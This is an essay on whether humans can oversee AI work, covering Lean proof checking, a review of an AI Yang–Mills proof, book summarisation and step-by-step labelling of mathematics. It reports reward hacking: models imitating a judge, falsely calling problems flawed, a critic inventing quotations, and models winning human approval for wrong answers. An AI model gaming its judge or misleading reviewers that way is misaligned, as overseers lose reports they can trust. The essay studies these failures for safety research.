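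An overseer also can't count on the other safeguards. Mathematicians needed decades of use to test the classification, and nobody can wait that long to approve an AI's security plan. The mathematicians who wrote the flawed proofs were also trying to be right, whereas an AI trained to pass review might learn to make false claims that nobody is likely to test by using them.

### What computers can take over

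In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) lists the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs. De Millo and his co-authors had predicted that machine-checked arguments would be too long and dull for people to read. They were right about the length, since Axiom's version of the classification runs to 43.1 million lines.

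A person could not check such a proof by hand. For one theorem on the way to the classification, *FormaTheoria* produced 30,298 linked statements, with chains of dependence up to 458 levels deep. By the compounding formula, people who misjudged one statement in 1,000 would almost certainly get some of these wrong. Software avoids errors caused by fatigue or trust in a famous author, but it can have faults. Kevin Buzzard mentions in a post on Xena that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof.

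Formal checking also removes most of the need to trust whoever split the task. When Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, people wrote no mathematics apart from the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic. AI agents chose all the intermediate statements. A badly chosen one could waste time, but it couldn't make a false goal pass, because Lean checks that the intermediate statements imply the goal. People only have to read the goal and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem there is little to read, because the goal is a short statement about whole numbers and powers.

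Formalizing a textbook requires much more human checking, because somebody has to compare every formal statement with the original. Quanta Magazine reported that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors.

Many AI-written proofs have no formal version. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45 percent came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. According to Harvard FAS, First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, found that one of the main problems was "how hard it is to check these solutions". People who mark a model's mathematics one step at a time do the same kind of checking on a smaller scale.

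### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. The version written for human readers is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

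A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate physicist David Gross, examined the proof. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones, and whether the formal and informal versions agreed.

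In a later statement, dated 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two didn't quite match, because the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, a problem that no proof checker tests for.

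A correct theorem can be too weak to support the claim it is meant to prove. Suppose an AI claims that there are exactly 172 primes between 1 and 1,024, and proves in Lean that the range contains 172 different primes. The proof is valid, but the theorem would also be true if there were 200. Anyone who carefully compares the claim with the theorem can see that the theorem leaves out "exactly".

In quantum field theory the comparison takes much more knowledge, partly because there are several definitions. In March, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) formalized a far simpler theory in *Formalization of QFT*, using a list of requirements called the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. In his blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, Peter Woit asked why they hadn't used the original Osterwalder–Schrader axioms, which are related but different, and guessed that this would have been too easy. Lean can check a proof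 under either definition, but it can't determine which one to use.

A proof can also depend mostly on a definition. In July 2025, a newcomer to Lean's discussion forum announced a 9,250-line formal proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem, based on a framework he had developed himself (Washburn, 2025, *New Member*). The main theorem states that something exists that satisfies a condition called `is_pure_su3_ym`. The computer checks this against the code's own definition of that condition, and only a person who knows the physics can tell whether the definition matches the name. The mass gap was still an open problem sixteen months later.

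The committee split its question into separate tests that the submission could pass or fail. But only people who understood the whole theory could see that OpenAI's own test was inadequate and decide which tests would be enough.

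## Step-by-step human feedback in training language models

Since 2021, developers have trained language models on people's judgments of individual parts of a task. They have mostly chosen tasks where they could later check the quality of the result, such as summarising novels and solving mathematics problems.

### Summarising books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to summarise whole novels. They describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. A program cut each book into about 200 sections of some 450 words, and the model summarised each section. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually after three rounds. The model also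 saw summaries of the text just before each passage.

At each level, labellers either wrote a summary themselves or chose the better of two. At the lowest level, they read a few paragraphs of the novel. At higher levels, they read the model's summaries from the level below and were told to judge the new summary against those, not the book. Judging one section took a few minutes, while reading and summarising a whole book took more than 13 hours.

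For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. They wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5 percent of its summaries and 5 on just over 15 percent. Its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, but a few were as good.

Quality fell towards the top of the tree. Summaries of whole books got clearly lower ratings than summaries at any single level, which labellers judged against their own inputs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. The feedback also got worse, because labellers agreed less when working from incoherent summaries. Training on the whole tree brought no improvement over training on only the opening sections of each book and the first summary that combined them. The researchers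 couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug.

Wu and colleagues blame some errors on splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level, who read only that summary, would have been right to prefer a version that kept the proposal. Labellers could therefore all follow the instructions and still approve a false summary. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to consult the book when summaries were confusing, but the models of the time could read only about 1,500 words at once.

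Other errors involved things that no single section makes plain. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. A growing resentment between two characters can disappear because each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The novel *In an Instant* is narrated by Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family. One summary said the crash killed her best friend Mo instead, but later described Mo at a wedding. The sections probably seldom name the narrator, which may explain the error.

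Telling the model the purpose of its work seemed to help. In a small test, the researchers gave the model a question about the book at every level of the tree. The final text contained the right answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so this method is obsolete. But the difficulty remains for any work too long for the overseer to read.

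### Marking the first wrong step

Process supervision means training a model on feedback about each step of its reasoning. A step label is a person's judgment of whether one step is correct. The alternative, outcome supervision, uses feedback on only the final answer.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school mathematics. Annotators read a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing that step. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every later one as incorrect.

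Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also marked only the first mistake in their later dataset, *ProcessBench*, because they considered the correctness of later steps debatable. Suppose a model calculates that x = 2 when it should be 3, and then writes 2x = 4. The second line follows from the first but is false, so sensible people could label it either way. Stopping at the first mistake also saves labellers time.

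To qualify, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions. Only 21 of 91 passed. Uesato and colleagues then gave a fifth of the training problems to two annotators and discarded the work of four people who often disagreed with the others. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92 percent of the time. (That figure is slightly flattering, because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to keep.)

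Agreement was much weaker when the final answer was right. Annotators gave the same verdict on 87 percent of these solutions, but most solutions had no obvious fault, so people who flagged a few at random would also have agreed most of the time. Averaged over the ten models tested, at least one of two annotators found a wrong step in 13.6 percent of the solutions, but both did in only 2.4 percent. For the model with the fewest such errors, the two never objected to the same solution. The researchers printed five solutions that annotators had rejected, including one that the researchers thought was fine, where the annotator had objected to a blank line.

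Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong final answer usually comes from a clear mistake, whereas a faulty step that still leads to a right answer can be subtle. This weakens the case that small steps reduce the need to trust overseers, because an overseer approving an AI's security plan has no wrong final answer from which to infer that a step must be faulty.

Step-by-step training improved the reasoning. A model trained to imitate people's written solutions got 22.3 percent of final answers wrong, and a model rewarded only for right answers got 23.5 percent wrong. But among solutions with right answers, annotators found wrong steps in 11.4 percent of the first model's and 19.8 percent of the second's. One solution gave the correct number of face masks a man uses in two days, but included the wrong step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

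The human step labels themselves added little. The researchers also trained verifiers, models that score solutions, and used them to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Among the chosen solutions that reached the right answer, 4.4 percent contained a wrong step when the verifier was trained on final answers, compared with 3.5 percent when it was trained on human step labels. Annotators disagreed often enough that this difference means little.

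Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for judging actions one at a time. An AI rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action without regard to its later effects, the AI gets no extra reward for doing this. However, people then have to understand the actions. Developers can train an AI to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption, but judging each placement would take an expert in chip design.

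### Eight hundred thousand labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and about 80 times more labels than an earlier study. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels for solutions to competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked steps as good, neutral or bad and, in most of the data, stopped at the first bad one. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution.

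When a verifier trained on these step labels picked one of many attempts at each problem, its pick was right 78 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for a verifier trained on final answers. (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives the gain as about 8 percent, which is the relative improvement.) The two verifiers learned from different sets of solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Step labels still did better in a smaller experiment that removed this difference, but those labels came from the large verifier instead of people.

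Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current verifier had rated highly. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also made the labellers' work a little like that of a debate judge, who sees the steps most likely to mislead, but nobody was choosing solutions to mislead the labellers. The researchers used the verifier only to pick among finished solutions, so they didn't test whether a model trained to get high scores from it would learn to exploit the labellers' mistakes.

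Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the PRM800K labellers followed detailed instructions and elaborate procedures, and that the cost pushed other researchers towards automatic labels.

### When experts can't agree on the mistake

Zheng and colleagues designed *ProcessBench* to test whether AI models can find the first wrong step in a solution. To make the answer key, they recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

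Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers threw out about 30 percent of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. The table covers the 3,400 that remained.

| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions |
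| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Counting the discarded solutions, the first three experts agreed on only about 46 percent of the solutions they labelled. In some of the other cases, they will have agreed that the solution was wrong but disagreed about where it first went wrong, which matters less to an overseer who only has to accept or reject it. But an overseer can't discard the cases on which people disagree, and there may be many of these on hard problems.

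The first column shows why final answers aren't enough. On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. (The solutions came from models that are now old, so current rates may be very different.)

Later datasets covered longer and more varied work. *FindTheFlaws*, which Gabriel Recchia and colleagues released in 2025, contains long answers on medicine, science, programming, mathematics and the invented language Lojban. Experts either confirmed each answer or marked its errors. *Hard2Verify*, from the same year, has 200 solutions to advanced competition problems, with about nine steps each. It reports more than 500 hours of human work, or at least 16 minutes per step. Even if much of that time was spent reading the problems and reviewing the labels, these steps were not small questions in the sense the defenders need.

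The annotators of PRM800K and *ProcessBench* also had help that the defenders don't promise in their reply. They saw the whole solution up to the step in question, and they could compare it with the right answer or a worked solution. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people would err if they saw one step in isolation and had no answer key.

### Replacing the labellers

Researchers soon found ways to label steps without people. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts, in which a model starts from a given step and finishes the solution several times. If the attempts reach the known final answer, the step counts as good. Training on these scores raised one small model's accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on grade-school problems and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on competition problems.

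A rollout measures whether a model can still reach the answer after a step, not whether the step is correct, since a model may recover from a wrong step or fail to finish after a right one. Zhang and colleagues, who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, compared verifiers trained on labels from people, from rollouts and from a model that read the solutions and judged each step.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Wrong steps located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | Average score on *ProcessBench* | Accuracy when choosing among eight solutions |
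| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 | 64.3% |

The score combines how often a verifier finds the first wrong step with how often it accepts a sound solution. The verifier trained on human labels scored best with the least data, but even it found fewer than a third of the mistakes on the hardest problems.

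In the last column, the ranking of the first three rows is almost reversed. In that test, a verifier gets credit for choosing a solution with the right answer even if the reasoning is wrong, so noticing faulty steps can count against it. Taking the most common answer scored 66.2 percent, more than any of the verifiers. A developer who looked only at this test might conclude that human step labels were not worth the money.

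Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions on which rollouts and the model judge agreed on the location of the first mistake, which left about 40 percent of the data. A verifier trained on this subset found mistakes much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

By 2025, having people label each step was no longer the usual way to improve reasoning models. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model mainly by checking final answers automatically. It listed step-by-step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because human labels were hard to collect at scale. *StepWiser* (2025) also describes human labelling of every step as generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets, and trains a model to judge the steps instead.

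More recent methods use other substitutes for people. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes labels from the Lean proof checker. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checks to build solutions whose first error is known in advance. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) scores steps by how confidently a large model routes them to its internal sub-networks. This takes few resources, but confidence can be high even when a step is false.

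Models have also become much better at judging other models' steps. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on *Hard2Verify*, using a score that balances catching wrong steps against accepting sound ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Opus was usually right when it marked a step wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. Pooling the findings of three copies of a cheaper model gave better results than Opus, mainly because it caught errors that one copy had missed.

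These tests still use human labels as the answer key. If the annotators all overlooked the same kind of mistake, a model that caught it would score lower than an otherwise equal model that also overlooked it.

### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Random errors in step labels largely average out in training, even when there are many of them. Suppose labellers err at random on 30 percent of steps, and each round of training reweights true and false steps in proportion to how often labellers approve them. If half of the model's steps are false at the start, only about 1.4 percent will be false after five rounds.

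Now suppose the labellers catch every ordinary mistake and wrongly reject only 5 percent of sound steps, but always approve one rare kind of false step. The model initially produces one of these for every 1,000 sound steps, so the labellers' overall error rate is about 5 percent. Because they approve the rare kind more often than sound steps, it becomes slightly more common each round. After 135 rounds there are as many of these false steps as sound ones, and after 200 rounds there are about 28 times as many.

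The second group of labellers looks far better on an ordinary test, but its labels train a worse model. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they would still favour the false step on average. A systematic error does less damage if false steps get no more reward than sound ones. But a false step can get more reward than an honest failure if it lets the model finish a problem it couldn't otherwise solve.

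Uesato and colleagues found that a model can learn to avoid some of the errors in its training labels. They trained a verifier on labels based only on final answers, so every step of a wrong solution was labelled wrong, including the sound steps before the mistake. The verifier still agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with its own training labels only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

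Rollout labels contain both kinds of error. *SCAN* (2025) treats them as noisy data and tries to remove the noise, but some of the errors follow a pattern. On hard problems, a model often fails to reach the right answer even from a sound step, so rollouts label many sound steps as wrong. That may be why the verifier trained on Qwen's rollouts rejected almost half of the sound solutions on Omni-MATH, even though it was trained on three times as much data as the verifier trained on human labels.

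*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a verifier's step scores can raise those scores by exploiting the verifier's systematic mistakes, without reasoning any better.

### A judge that stopped checking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind watched a model learn to exploit a judge. The judge of the debates was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, not a person. It stayed the same throughout and supervised a stronger model that was learning to solve competition mathematics.

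In the version without debate, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the reward was their average. Averaging removed much of the random error, but the model still learned to influence the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge, writing in an authoritative tone and declaring problems flawed. By 30 percent of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained an imitation of the judge or of another participant. The judge's written responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the model's reasoning.

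In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's accuracy held about steady for much longer than it did without debate. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without debate and 77.3 percent when an answer key replaced the judge. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more when developers have no answer key to help them decide when to stop training.

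The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a 150-word limit, and they think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of this weakness.

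The researchers also had the model write its solutions in short, numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell quickly. They suspect the format made the mathematics harder. Short steps alone didn't make the judge harder to fool, but the judge still read the whole solution and ruled on the final answer, so the experiment didn't test judging steps in isolation.

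Defenders can fairly say that a person would soon notice a solution that was falsely presented as speaking for her and could tell the developers, whereas a frozen model can't learn from being fooled. But people don't notice every trick. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval for answers about long passages and for computer programs. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, and people with a few minutes to check the models' work approved wrong answers more often than they had before the training.
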